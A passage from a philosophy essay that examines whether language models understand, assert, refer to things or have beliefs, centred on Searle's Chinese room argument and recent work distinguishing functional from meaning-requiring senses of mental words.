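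She seems to be asserting something without knowing what she is asserting. She commits herself only to what someone said, but she could also rely on the other speaker and simply say, "There's a bat stuck in the window, but I don't know which kind." If the first speaker meant the animal and the thing in the window is a baseball bat, she has passed on a falsehood, though she can fairly blame him for it.

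Sita understands the rest of her sentence and knows both of the things that "bat" could mean, but people can assert something while understanding less. Suppose a plumber tells a tenant that the ballcock has perished, and she tells her landlord. She doesn't know what a ballcock is, or that "perished" here means that the rubber has decayed, but it is natural to say that she told him the ballcock had perished. Ella knows none of the words in her sentence. If she repeats it to a Finn, we would more readily say that she delivered a message than that she claimed that whales are mammals. There is no obvious point between the tenant and Ella at which asserting stops, so "assert" may be vague about how much a speaker has to know.

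All these speakers intend to pass something on. The tenant, for example, means to tell the landlord whatever the plumber meant, and she knows he may act on it. So someone can assert something without knowing much about what it means, but these cases give us no reason to think they can do so without intending to pass something on.

### Borrowed names

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that very little intention is needed for words to refer. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her maths teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong and she couldn't tell him from anyone else. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by her contact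 with people who use "Peano" as his name. They think the same explanation could apply to a model, because its training text also consists of words that people have used with their meanings.

Kripke also required that someone who borrows a name intend to use it as the lender did. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this can only be a very light intention, roughly to belong to a linguistic community. They have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but see no clear argument that they can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention couldn't determine which sort of bat a speaker means.

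Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain Lucy's deference in a way that may help their opponents. She acquired a concept of Peano from the website, can combine it with her other concepts, and is disposed to use the name "Peano" to express the results. She can do all this without thinking about the website or about deferring to it. They say that a model can't have such a concept, but the experiments in which researchers replaced "France" with "China" suggest that models have something similar for countries. A model that learned a concept of Peano from text, and produced the name because of that concept, would use the name much as Lucy does.

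Even if a model's words refer to things, it doesn't follow that the model has asserted anything. The word "Peano" on the spine of a book refers to Peano, but the book isn't telling anyone about him.

### Following a convention

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the debate has relied too much on theories of how mental states have meaning. He doubts that a model trained only to predict words meets the conditions in these theories. But what a word means depends on a language that already exists, and he argues that a model can use that language without having meaningful mental states of its own.

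He draws on Emma Borg's point that a convention may need speakers' intentions to get started, but not every time someone follows it. For example, people had to decide that a red traffic light would mean stop, but nobody has to intend anything each time a light turns red.

Grindrod offers one way to develop the idea, using Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognise the person who has the name and add new information about him. Consumers take over the information that others have gathered. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can still talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers. This partly supports the sceptic, since the model's words depend on other speakers for their connection with things.

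Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in one naming practice and not another, partly to deal with names that several people share. Grindrod drops this requirement and considers letting the later conversation determine what a word meant. If a user asks whether the bat will fly away and the chatbot says that bats often leave at dusk, we could conclude that it was talking about the animal. However, if Sita's friends went on to talk about baseball, that wouldn't make her original statement true. Her own later remarks would have to count for more than theirs, and the obvious reason is that they reveal what she meant. Grindrod accepts that much more work is needed on words like "that", which depend heavily on context.

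His other source is Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its history. People keep using a sentence form because it benefits both speakers and hearers, and the function of a declarative sentence is to give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence gets this function from its origin and has it even when it fails to perform it, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. A model reproduces words because of how people used them before. The ant's trail has no such function, because it wasn't produced that way. On this account, the characters that come out of the Chinese room have meaning, because whoever wrote the rulebook chose them for their use in Chinese. Searle could agree, since his argument is about what the man knows.

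### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald explain how a language model's output could inherit its meaning from human writing even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On their view, bibliotechnism, a model is like a library or a photocopier, which transmits what people have written. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the copy still means that Shakespeare was born in 1564, because of its connection with what the author wrote.

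The difficulty is that language models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence means nothing, because the words came together only by luck. A second program copies a whole sentence and replaces the names in it. It may print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of what someone wrote. They think language models preserve a richer property, which they call intelligibility. A text is intelligible if a person could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but it would produce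 gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

They then raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe them under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one had ever called him that, so the model can't have copied the reference. The problem is harder if a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because the parts didn't exist before the model drew them.

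Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources of human intentions that might give a model's text meaning. The first is training on human feedback, but models trained without it also produce text that seems to mean something. The second is the model's designers. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about and still mean that temperature, because of its makers' intentions. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are while another builds the same model as a chatbot, and it would be strange if only the second team's model could refer to Robespierre. The third is the user, but a random process might produce the same prompt by chance. The fourth is the reader. If a reader's interpretation is enough, words formed in the sand by the wind also mean something. Requiring the interpretation to give readers knowledge excludes the wind, but not a frog that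 evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before it rains.

"Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" suggests that the model may have intentions after all, if an account like Dennett's is right and we can explain its behaviour well by supposing so. A defender of bibliotechnism could instead try to explain the new name without attributing intentions to the model. English has conventions for introducing names, as in "Let's call her Marion", and the training texts contain many examples of them. By copying that pattern, a model could give a new name to whoever its description fits. But much of the description of Marion Starlight also fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just. A human author could settle which of them the name refers to by telling us whom she had in mind. For the model, we would want to know whether an internal concept of Robespierre had guided the description.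 If it had, the comparison with a photocopier would no longer be very helpful.

### Who answers for a falsehood

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for the airline's bereavement fare after his trip. The information was wrong, and the airline refused him the discount. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

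The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything. *Chatting with Bots* uses the name "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" for the claim that some chatbot output counts as assertion, and finds serious arguments on both sides. Several proposals avoid a plain yes or no, and they differ over who is responsible for a statement like the chatbot's.

One view is that the airline made the assertion and used the chatbot to make it, as it might use a spokesman. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers who have written about responsibility for chatbots' speech take a view of this kind and hold the owners responsible. Löhr objects that when someone tells you something, you are entitled to hold that speaker to it, and holding the owner responsible doesn't replace that entitlement. He thinks responsibility is best attributed to the chatbot itself,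 so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

The airline's liability shows that the proxy view works well for some purposes. It works less well when a general assistant gives a wrong date for a battle. The developer never considered the question and may have told users not to rely on such answers, so it is a stretch to say that the developer asserted the date. We can challenge the chatbot, which may then give its reasons or withdraw the claim, but we can't easily make it face any consequences for having been wrong.

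In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for asserting. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training to make its answers correct may allow it to meet that requirement, but they don't think this is enough for assertion. A user's complaint could count as a sanction because it changes what the model writes next, but this effect usually ends with the conversation, while a person caught in a falsehood loses some standing with everyone who hears about it.

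*Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes that chatbots make proto-assertions, which are precursors to full assertion. They can be compared to what a small child says when she points at a cow and calls it "Doggy!" We correct her, and we may believe her when she says that someone is at the door, but we don't hold her to her word as we would an adult. The comparison is inexact, because a child's parents expect her to grow into a full speaker.

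Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) anticipated the idea of ersatz meaning by treating chatbots' words as props in a game of make-believe. An actor can use a banana as Brutus's dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it had in mind. In the same way, we can treat a chatbot's output as speech although it literally means nothing. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If we imagine Italy as a boot, we can learn that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the foot. Mallory thinks we gain knowledge in a similar way when Siri answers that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. People talk easily to chatbots they know to be programs, which gives his view some support, but someone who takes Siri's answer literally learns the name of the capital just as well.

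| Proposal | Who answers for a falsehood | How a hearer can gain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full assertion | The chatbot | By taking its word |
| Assertion by proxy | The person or company that uses it to speak | By trusting that person or company |
| Proto-assertion | Presumably those in charge of it, as with a small child | By relying on it within limits |
| Make-believe | Nobody asserted anything, though the maker may answer for a faulty product | As from a map or an instrument |

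Knowledge of meaning does not decide between these proposals. The tenant can answer for her message about the ballcock without knowing what a ballcock is, and a chatbot that knew what every word meant might still be impossible to sanction. We could define a functional sense of "assert", assert-F, as putting a meaningful sentence forward as true so that others can rely on it or challenge it. A chatbot can assert-F without knowing what its sentence means. But this definition leaves open who has to answer for a false sentence, whereas in ordinary assertion it is usually clear that the speaker does.

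### The argument from cooperation

Some philosophers think that models lack abilities that speech acts need. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't understand causal relations, and so can't understand other minds, which he thinks speech acts require. This looks less secure for a coding model that runs a command, sees what it does and tries another. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a different argument, based on Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity. Grice held that people who talk rationally try to serve the purpose of the conversation by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari says that this takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's goal in the conversation proper weight and to act accordingly. His argument is:

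1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of it.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models cannot assert.

Almotahari defends premise 2 by asking what we owe to someone who shows us discursive respect. Suppose you ask a stranger at a station whether he needs help, and walk off as soon as he starts to explain. You wrong him, because in a joint activity respect calls for respect in return. But if you close the browser while a chatbot is answering, you do nothing wrong. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would owe it some.

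A simpler explanation of why closing the browser is harmless is that nobody gets hurt. Almotahari himself suggests that models aren't owed respect because they lack the necessary kind of vulnerability. But a system could give your goal proper weight without being vulnerable. He replies to this sort of objection that discursive respect is important partly because it creates an obligation. That may be true, but the obligation isn't what helps a hearer learn. You can learn from a doctor who takes care to answer your question correctly, whether or not you owe her anything.

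Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn about their flight in the same way. Almotahari denies that passengers learn in the same way in both cases, unless the employee is performing a mindless task. He suggests that models may pass on knowledge as animals do with their signals. But passengers rarely think about the announcer's attitude to them. They trust the airport, which is responsible for the announcement in both cases.

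Almotahari says he uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for a particular way of passing on knowledge. He also allows a colloquial sense that covers broadly declarative speech, including that of very young children who can't yet cooperate as Grice required. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a functional sense of "assert".

He also argues that models may not know what sentences mean. Following Dummett, he compares truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't fully have the concept of winning. Likewise, he says, to understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, one must know how to aim at truth when asserting things to others. Since models lack discursive respect, he thinks they don't know how to do this, and he asks how they could then know what a declarative sentence means.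 He accepts that an injured violinist can know how to play a sonata she is unable to play, but says that her injury only prevents her from using what she has, whereas models are missing something. Yet some people are missing it too. A con man who has never cared about anyone else's goals gives them weight only when doing so benefits him, and he may still know exactly what his victims will take his sentences to mean.

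## Whether the split answers Searle

If "think", "know", "understand" and "assert" each have a functional sense, whether already in English or newly introduced, Searle's argument could succeed for the sense that requires knowledge of meaning and fail for the functional one. But Searle knew in 1980 that people apply mental words to machines by undemanding standards, and he did not think this helped his opponents.

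### The argument in each sense

With "understand" in the meaning-requiring sense, the argument is:

1. Running a program does not by itself give anything knowledge of what its symbols mean.
2. Whatever does not know what its symbols mean does not understand-M anything by means of them.
3. So nothing understands-M anything just by running a program.

Premise 2 is true by definition, so anyone who accepts premise 1 has to accept the conclusion. If we replace "understand-M" with "understand-F" throughout, premise 2 becomes false, because Schank's program could meet his functional definition of understanding a story without knowing what a hamburger is. The argument then doesn't show that running a program is never enough for understanding-F.

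Searle's conclusion that a program alone doesn't understand could be true of understanding-F even if his argument for it fails. If understanding-F a story takes only answering questions and drawing inferences, the right program is enough. If it also takes checking things in the world, as the coding model did when it looked up the operating system, then a program needs something to check. Searle would then be right that a program alone doesn't understand-F, but only in the way that a navigation program alone can't tell you where you are, and nothing about meaning would follow from that.

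### Doors, adding machines and thermostats

Searle complained in 1980 of "fancy footwork" with the word "understanding". His critics kept telling him that understanding comes in degrees, kinds and levels, and he agreed. He understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he thought his car and adding machine understood nothing, although people say a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or an adding machine "knows how" to add and subtract but not to divide.

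Searle called these remarks metaphors. He said our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes too. If Schank's program understood stories only as the door understands instructions, he wrote, "the issue would not be worth discussing". He was arguing against the stronger claim, made by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1963, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

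A defender of the split seems to face an awkward choice. If understanding-F is what the door does, Searle doesn't care about it. If it is what people do, he has an argument against it. But a word can have a second sense that is neither a metaphor nor the ordinary one. In physics, you do work on a suitcase by moving it, and the amount of work is the force you apply multiplied by the distance:

*W* = *Fd*.

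In physics, lifting a 20-kilogram suitcase half a metre takes about 98 joules of work (20 × 9.8 × 0.5), but holding it still for ten minutes takes none. This is a literal sense of "work", and engineers find it worth discussing. A functional sense of "understand" could be just as literal and useful.

However, Searle can say that anyone who answers him with understand-F is changing the subject, like a physicist who tells a tired porter that he has not been working, since the suitcase has not moved.

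Searle took a similar view of belief. McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold. Searle asserted "without argument" that they have none, and that any theory on which they do is false. But he did give supporters of strong AI a reason to worry. They wanted a science of the mind, and he thought such a science should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, then the mind is everywhere and there is no such difference to explain. He also asked what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational.

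This is a good objection to using a very broad notion, such as quasi-belief, as a theory of what minds are, though Chalmers doesn't use it that way. It is much weaker against a functional sense that requires a state to play a part in reasoning. Several items on Searle's list are differences in function. A belief is strong partly because it takes a lot of evidence to dislodge it, and dogmatic because hardly any evidence will. The coding model's state about Linux could be strong or weak in this way, unlike any state of a thermostat. Anxiety is harder to account for, but many of people's beliefs don't make them anxious or secure.

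### The thirsty lawn

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three sentences about thirst. "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state, which has original intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" describes the lawn only as if it had such a state, which Searle called as-if intentionality. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality, since its meaning depends on French speakers. He argued that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality. If it were, we would have to say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom, because we can describe it as cleverly picking the easiest route.

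Searle later put more weight on whether a feature depends on observers. Money, unlike mountains, exists only because people treat certain things as money. In his 2014 review "What Your Computer Can't Know", he applied this distinction to machines. He wrote that a person who adds 2 and 2 is really computing, whatever anyone else thinks (passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence*, 2017). A pocket calculator goes through electrical changes that become a computation only when someone interprets them as one. He treated intelligence the same way. We can call a computer intelligent relative to our interests, but he wrote that superintelligent computers would still have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, 2014).

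So Searle had already distinguished two senses of these words. Someone who says only that computers think in a second sense of "think" is repeating a point he accepted. To disagree with him, a defender of the functional sense has to show that the states it refers to are unlike the lawn's thirst, and that a system would have them even if nobody ever described it.

The 2014 review also shows why the functional sense can matter even if it is a concession. Searle thought it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill, but unrealistic to imagine computers setting out to destroy us on their own, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". That conclusion doesn't follow from his distinction. A heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft whether or not it wants to. A system that kept choosing actions that led to some result, and found new ones when blocked, could do great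 harm without wanting anything in Searle's sense. We would need the functional sense of "want" to predict what it would do.

### Content that makes a difference

In "Machines and the Mental", a 1985 lecture, the philosopher Fred Dretske denied that a computer even adds. We decide that its symbols stand for numbers, but the machine responds only to their physical form and would do the same if we decided they stood for vegetables. For a machine to add, he argued, the symbols must mean something to the machine, and their meaning must help explain what it does. A few years later, he gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

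The functional sense, as we first defined it, does not meet this demand. A state can help a system answer questions because of its physical form, even if the fact that it is about hamburgers contributes nothing. So a defender of the split who wants to do more than concede to Searle has to add that functional states have content of their own, and that this content affects what the system does.

Dretske suggested that learning can bring this about. Suppose a rat finds that pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. A state in its brain occurs when the light is on, and because of this, learning causes that state to make the rat press the bar. So what the state indicates explains why it has that effect. Training could do the same for a language model, much as Mollo and Millière suggest. If developers reward a coding model when its commands work, training will tend to strengthen any internal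 state that tracks the operating system, because it tracks the operating system.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, looks for content in structure instead. Take a set of things in the world and a rule *f* that matches each of them with a state of the model. The model reflects the structure of the world if

*R*(model)(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) ≈ *R*(world)(*a*, *b*),

where each *R* measures how close or similar two items are. If the things are cities, the model's states for Paris and Brussels should be closer together than its states for Paris and Tokyo. Kim reports that Llama 2 models, which learned only from text, turned out to represent geographical coordinates.

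Kim's more general evidence is that models trained separately, some on text and some on pictures, come to arrange their internal states in similar ways. Kim infers that the world explains the similarity, because it is what the models have in common. This is a reasonable inference from how models resemble each other, but it doesn't measure how they resemble the world. Kim also reports later work that corrected for the size of the networks, which can distort the measurements. After the correction, the overall resemblance was much weaker, though things that were neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in another.

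Structure also does not determine what the states are about. A map of Europe and its mirror image have the same distances, so distances alone cannot determine which side is east. Kim accepts that tracking something is not understanding it, and gives the example of a thermostat tracking temperature without understanding heat. A causal history of the kind Dretske described would help determine what the states are about, but would not show that anything understands them.

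Searle also had an answer to the appeal to causal histories. Replying to critics of his 1980 article, he supposed that the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung was causally connected to actual egg foo yung. The man in the room has no way of knowing this, so the symbol still means nothing to him. That is true, but a state can have content, as a dog's belief about its dinner does, even if nobody knows the meaning of any symbol. Dretske asked whether the content affects what the system does. The man's ignorance answers that question only if his states are the ones we should examine.

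### Whose understanding it would be

If the room understands-F the story about the hamburger, something other than the man must be doing the understanding. His rules make him write, in Chinese, that the customer left without paying, but if you ask him in English whether anyone in the story left without paying, he doesn't know. The states that function as understanding have no effect on what he says or believes outside this one activity, so they belong to something else. A defender of the functional sense therefore still needs some version of the systems reply, and has to respond to Searle's story of the man who memorises the rules.

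Searle argued that once the man has memorised everything, "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", so if he does not understand Chinese, no part of him does. But a part can do something that the whole person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the room describes a chess program that Alan Turing wrote in the 1940s for a person to carry out on paper. The person could follow it without knowing that it was about chess, and write down moves such as "N-KB3" as mere strings of characters. The article raises the question of whether someone who memorised this program would then know how to play chess. He could not say what a knight is. Still, his opponent would have to allow for threats to her queen, so it is useful to say that something in him is playing chess, even if he is not.

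McCarthy's reply in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) resembles Block and Cole's idea of two persons in one head. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. He said that Jekyll may understand Chinese even though Hyde does not, provided that Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Searle had considered the idea that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that this confuses the man, who knows about squiggles, with the process he is carrying out. If you ask the man in written Chinese whether he understands Chinese, the rules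 will presumably produce the answer "Of course", but if you ask him in English, he will say no. Searle answered that the Chinese reply proves nothing, because no meaning attaches to the characters.

He was right that the reply is poor evidence of understanding-M, since whoever wrote the rulebook would want the reply to be "Of course" in any case. But the two conflicting answers show that the man's body contains two largely separate sets of states, one producing the English answers and the other the Chinese ones. This is enough for a defender of the functional sense to say that Jekyll understands-F Chinese and Hyde does not.

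Searle's other objection was that the systems reply proves too much. He said that his stomach processes information at some level of description, so if input, output and a program between them are enough for understanding, his stomach understands too. Pointing out that the stomach takes in food rather than information doesn't answer this, because the Chinese contains no information from the man's point of view either, and an interpreter could treat the contents of a stomach as information.

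The obvious answer is that a stomach has no states that would produce sensible replies to questions about hamburgers. But if an ingenious interpreter could read such replies into a stomach's movements, the stomach would understand-F whatever he wanted it to, and using "understand" in the functional sense would be no better than calling a lawn thirsty.

### Whether computation needs an observer

In a 1990 lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle turned this worry into a second argument against computers. Computing is manipulating symbols, and he held, as he did against Fodor, that something is a symbol only if somebody treats it as one, whatever its physical properties. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the Chinese room shows that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and that the new argument extends it by showing that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics".

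In the Chinese room argument, Searle took it for granted that a computer really runs a program, and denied only that this amounts to understanding. In the new argument, he denied that a machine runs a program independently of how we describe it. If he was right, a system's functional states might also depend on observers, at least if we describe those states as steps in a computation.

Searle supported the argument in part by noting that the same program can run on chips, water pipes or anything else with enough parts. The wall behind him had so many molecules that some pattern in their movements probably matched the structure of WordStar, a popular word processor of the time. On the textbook definition of computation, the wall would then be running WordStar. He recognised that a stricter definition might exclude the wall. But as Preston points out, he thought the deeper problem was that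 someone would still have to treat the physical states as symbols.

Chalmers supplied a stricter definition in the 1990s. Think of a program as a list of rules of the form "in state *S*, given input *I*, go to state *S*′ and produce output *O*". A physical system runs the program if we can match its physical states, inputs and outputs with those in the rules so that, for every rule,

being in a state that matches *S* and receiving an input that matches *I* would reliably cause the system to enter a state that matches *S*′ and produce an output that matches *O*.

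For Chalmers, a physical system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. A calculator that adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 255 must be able to give the right answer for all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, including those nobody ever enters. We might match the molecules in a wall with the steps of one sum after the event, but nothing about the wall ensures that the molecules would have moved in a suitably different way if the numbers had been different. For more complicated programs, Chalmers also requires separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. A wall does not meet these conditions for running WordStar, nor does a stomach for holding a conversation in Chinese.

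This deals with the wall, and I think it also deals with most of the deeper problem. We choose which program to compare a machine with, but whether the machine fits it depends on the machine, just as choosing to measure a table in metres doesn't make it two metres long. White quotes Searle's remark that without an observer there is "just an electronic circuit". But on Chalmers's account, a circuit runs a program by having the right pattern of causes and effects.

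Searle was still right that some descriptions of what a circuit computes depend on us. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage when both its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If high stands for "true" and low for "false", the circuit computes "and". If high stands for "false" and low for "true", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Nothing in the circuit settles which it computes, but both descriptions fit the same pattern of voltages. That pattern does not depend on us, so the functional sense can rely on it.

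Searle also said in 1980 that functions are always attributed relative to an observer. He later explained that we say the heart's function is to pump blood because we value life. That may be true of functions in the sense of purposes, but the functional sense of "understand" needs only causal roles. A state of the coding model would make it run Linux commands even if nobody valued the result.

Chalmers's reply therefore defends functional states against Searle's second argument but does not give them any content. For example, the circuit's causal structure does not determine whether it computes "and" or "or". Something else must determine that, such as a history of learning or connections with the rest of the world.

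### Concession or correction

A defender of the split can concede to Searle that computers do not understand-M anything just by running a program, and use understand-F as a separate word for something that engineers and psychologists want to study. This position is consistent, and Searle's arguments give us no reason to reject it. He might call it trivial, as he did when people replied to the Chinese room by promising to build whatever machine thinking turned out to require. He objected that they had redefined artificial intelligence as anything that artificially produces cognition, which left no thesis to test. But claims about understanding-F can be tested, such as the claim that a single state lies behind a model's answers about both whales and mammals.

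A far more ambitious claim is that the functional states are fully mental, so that a system that believes-F something also believes it. Searle's account of artificial hearts gives this claim some support. He accepted that an artificial heart is a real heart, although it contains no muscle, because it pumps blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. So he judged hearts by what they do. He thought an artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce what brains do, by which he meant causing consciousness.

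A functionalist can reply that brains also work out sums, plan journeys and answer questions. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of someone working out a sum produces the actual answer. For these activities, there seems to be no difference between a model and the real thing. Searle would say that the computer produces only marks which we read as an answer. But a computer that plans a route and steers a car along it gets the car to the right place however we read its marks.

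Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, makes a different objection to the comparison in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An artificial heart copies only some of what a natural heart does. It may not skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. O'Gorman concludes that being an artificial version of something is a matter of degree, and that computers resemble intelligent beings in some respects. This is sensible, but it doesn't refute Searle, because a thing can resemble another in many respects and still lack the essential one. An artificial heart that did everything except pump blood would be useless. The claim that functional states are fully mental needs an argument that causing consciousness, or knowing what words mean, isn't essential to a mind in the way that pumping is essential to a heart, and the split between two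 senses doesn't provide that argument.

### A test for verbal disputes

The split might also show that Searle and his critics never really disagreed. The blog New Savanna comes close to this view and calls Searle's distinction between two ways of computing "rather like a semantic quibble". It asks why anyone should care what we call a machine if we can build it from ordinary circuits and it argues with us about whether it is intelligent.

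In William James's famous example of a verbal dispute, a squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if this means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, behind it and on its other side. Once people agree on where the man and the squirrel were, they have nothing left to argue about.

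Chalmers proposed a test in 2011 that works on the same principle. Both sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. If they don't, the dispute was verbal. For the Chinese room, they have to stop using "understand", "think" and "know".

| Question without the disputed words | Searle | A functionalist critic |
|---|---|---|
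| Do the room's answers satisfy native speakers? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the man pick out the things that the characters stand for? | No | No |
| Does the system have a causal structure that produces suitable answers? | Yes, but calling it computation depends on an observer | Yes, and this is enough for it to compute |
| Are any of the system's states about hamburgers, whoever interprets them? | No | Yes, if they have the right connections or history |
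| Is the system conscious of what the characters mean? | No | Critics disagree |

The disagreement about content remains after the split, so the dispute as a whole is not verbal, but some versions of the dispute are. Someone who uses the split as a concession, and makes no claim about content or consciousness, does not disagree with Searle once the disputed words are set aside. In Almond's interview *John Searle* (2009), Searle said that whether a computer can think "all depends on what you mean" by "computer" and by "think". He then took thinking to mean conscious thought. A person who meant think-F could answer the question differently without contradicting him.

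That interview also raises a problem for Searle. His 1980 article was about understanding, but by 2010 he was saying it had shown that programs are insufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument does not directly support the shift to consciousness. Wright complains in Nonzero that if understanding requires experience, Searle's view becomes immune to counterargument, because we can't find out whether a computer has experiences. If "understand" meant "consciously understand" all along, the dispute in the table's last row is the important one. The story of the room does little to settle it, because it establishes that the man has no experience of what the Chinese means but leaves open whether the system does.

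Kim extends the test by replacing the question of whether a system understands with three questions: whether its internal states reflect the structure of the world, whether it has access to those states, and whether it has experiences. A system might do well on one and badly on another. Kim says that the Chinese room has experience but almost no such structure or access, and so resembles the programs of 1980 more than it resembles a language model. This description is odd because the man supplies all the experience, and a system that converses as well as a native speaker presumably needs more structure than a list of unconnected shapes.

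Kim also thinks that Searle's argument persuades us because it pictures a man with a rulebook, and that it is less persuasive when we picture a different machine. But Searle also used other pictures, including one in which the man turns valves in a network of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Such a system would have much of the structure that Kim describes, yet Searle still denied that it understood anything. His conclusion therefore does not depend on the rulebook, even if our willingness to believe it does. Kim's three questions help organise the evidence, but Searle could answer yes to the questions about structure and access and insist that they are not about understanding.

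### Doing without the split

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a more generous conclusion about language models without using a second sense of any word. They treat ordinary observations as evidence, for example that ChatGPT understands the question when you ask it what the capital of France is. They then argue from connections between mental states that something that understands and answers questions will also have such things as beliefs, knowledge and aims. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They deny that "ChatGPT understands questions" is a metaphor, loose talk or pretence. They also deny being functionalists, so they are not using "understand" for understanding-F.

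Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the argument that a language model is just a text predictor. They say a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also valuable. This example fits Searle's view. The bill is valuable only because people treat it as money, and he thinks a computer is intelligent only because people treat it as intelligent. The example shows that a thing can be more than its materials, but not that it can be so regardless of how people treat it.

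Searle would object to Cappelen and Dever's starting point, because people also observe that an automatic door knows when to open. If the observation about ChatGPT is evidence of understanding, Cappelen and Dever need to explain why the one about the door isn't. Their principle about connections offers a way to do this. Nothing else follows from saying that the door knows someone is coming. The door doesn't identify the person, plan what to do next, or answer questions. But understanding a question about France is connected to much else that ChatGPT does. These connections are differences in function, but Cappelen and Dever can use them as evidence of understanding without saying that understanding consists in them, just as a doctor can use a fever as evidence of an infection.

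Searle accepted part of this. He wrote in 1980 that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to it, as long as we knew nothing more. But we would withdraw the attribution once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever think that learning how a language model works gives us no reason to do so, because a description of its workings doesn't rule out that it understands. Searle argued that it does, because a man could carry out the same steps and understand nothing.

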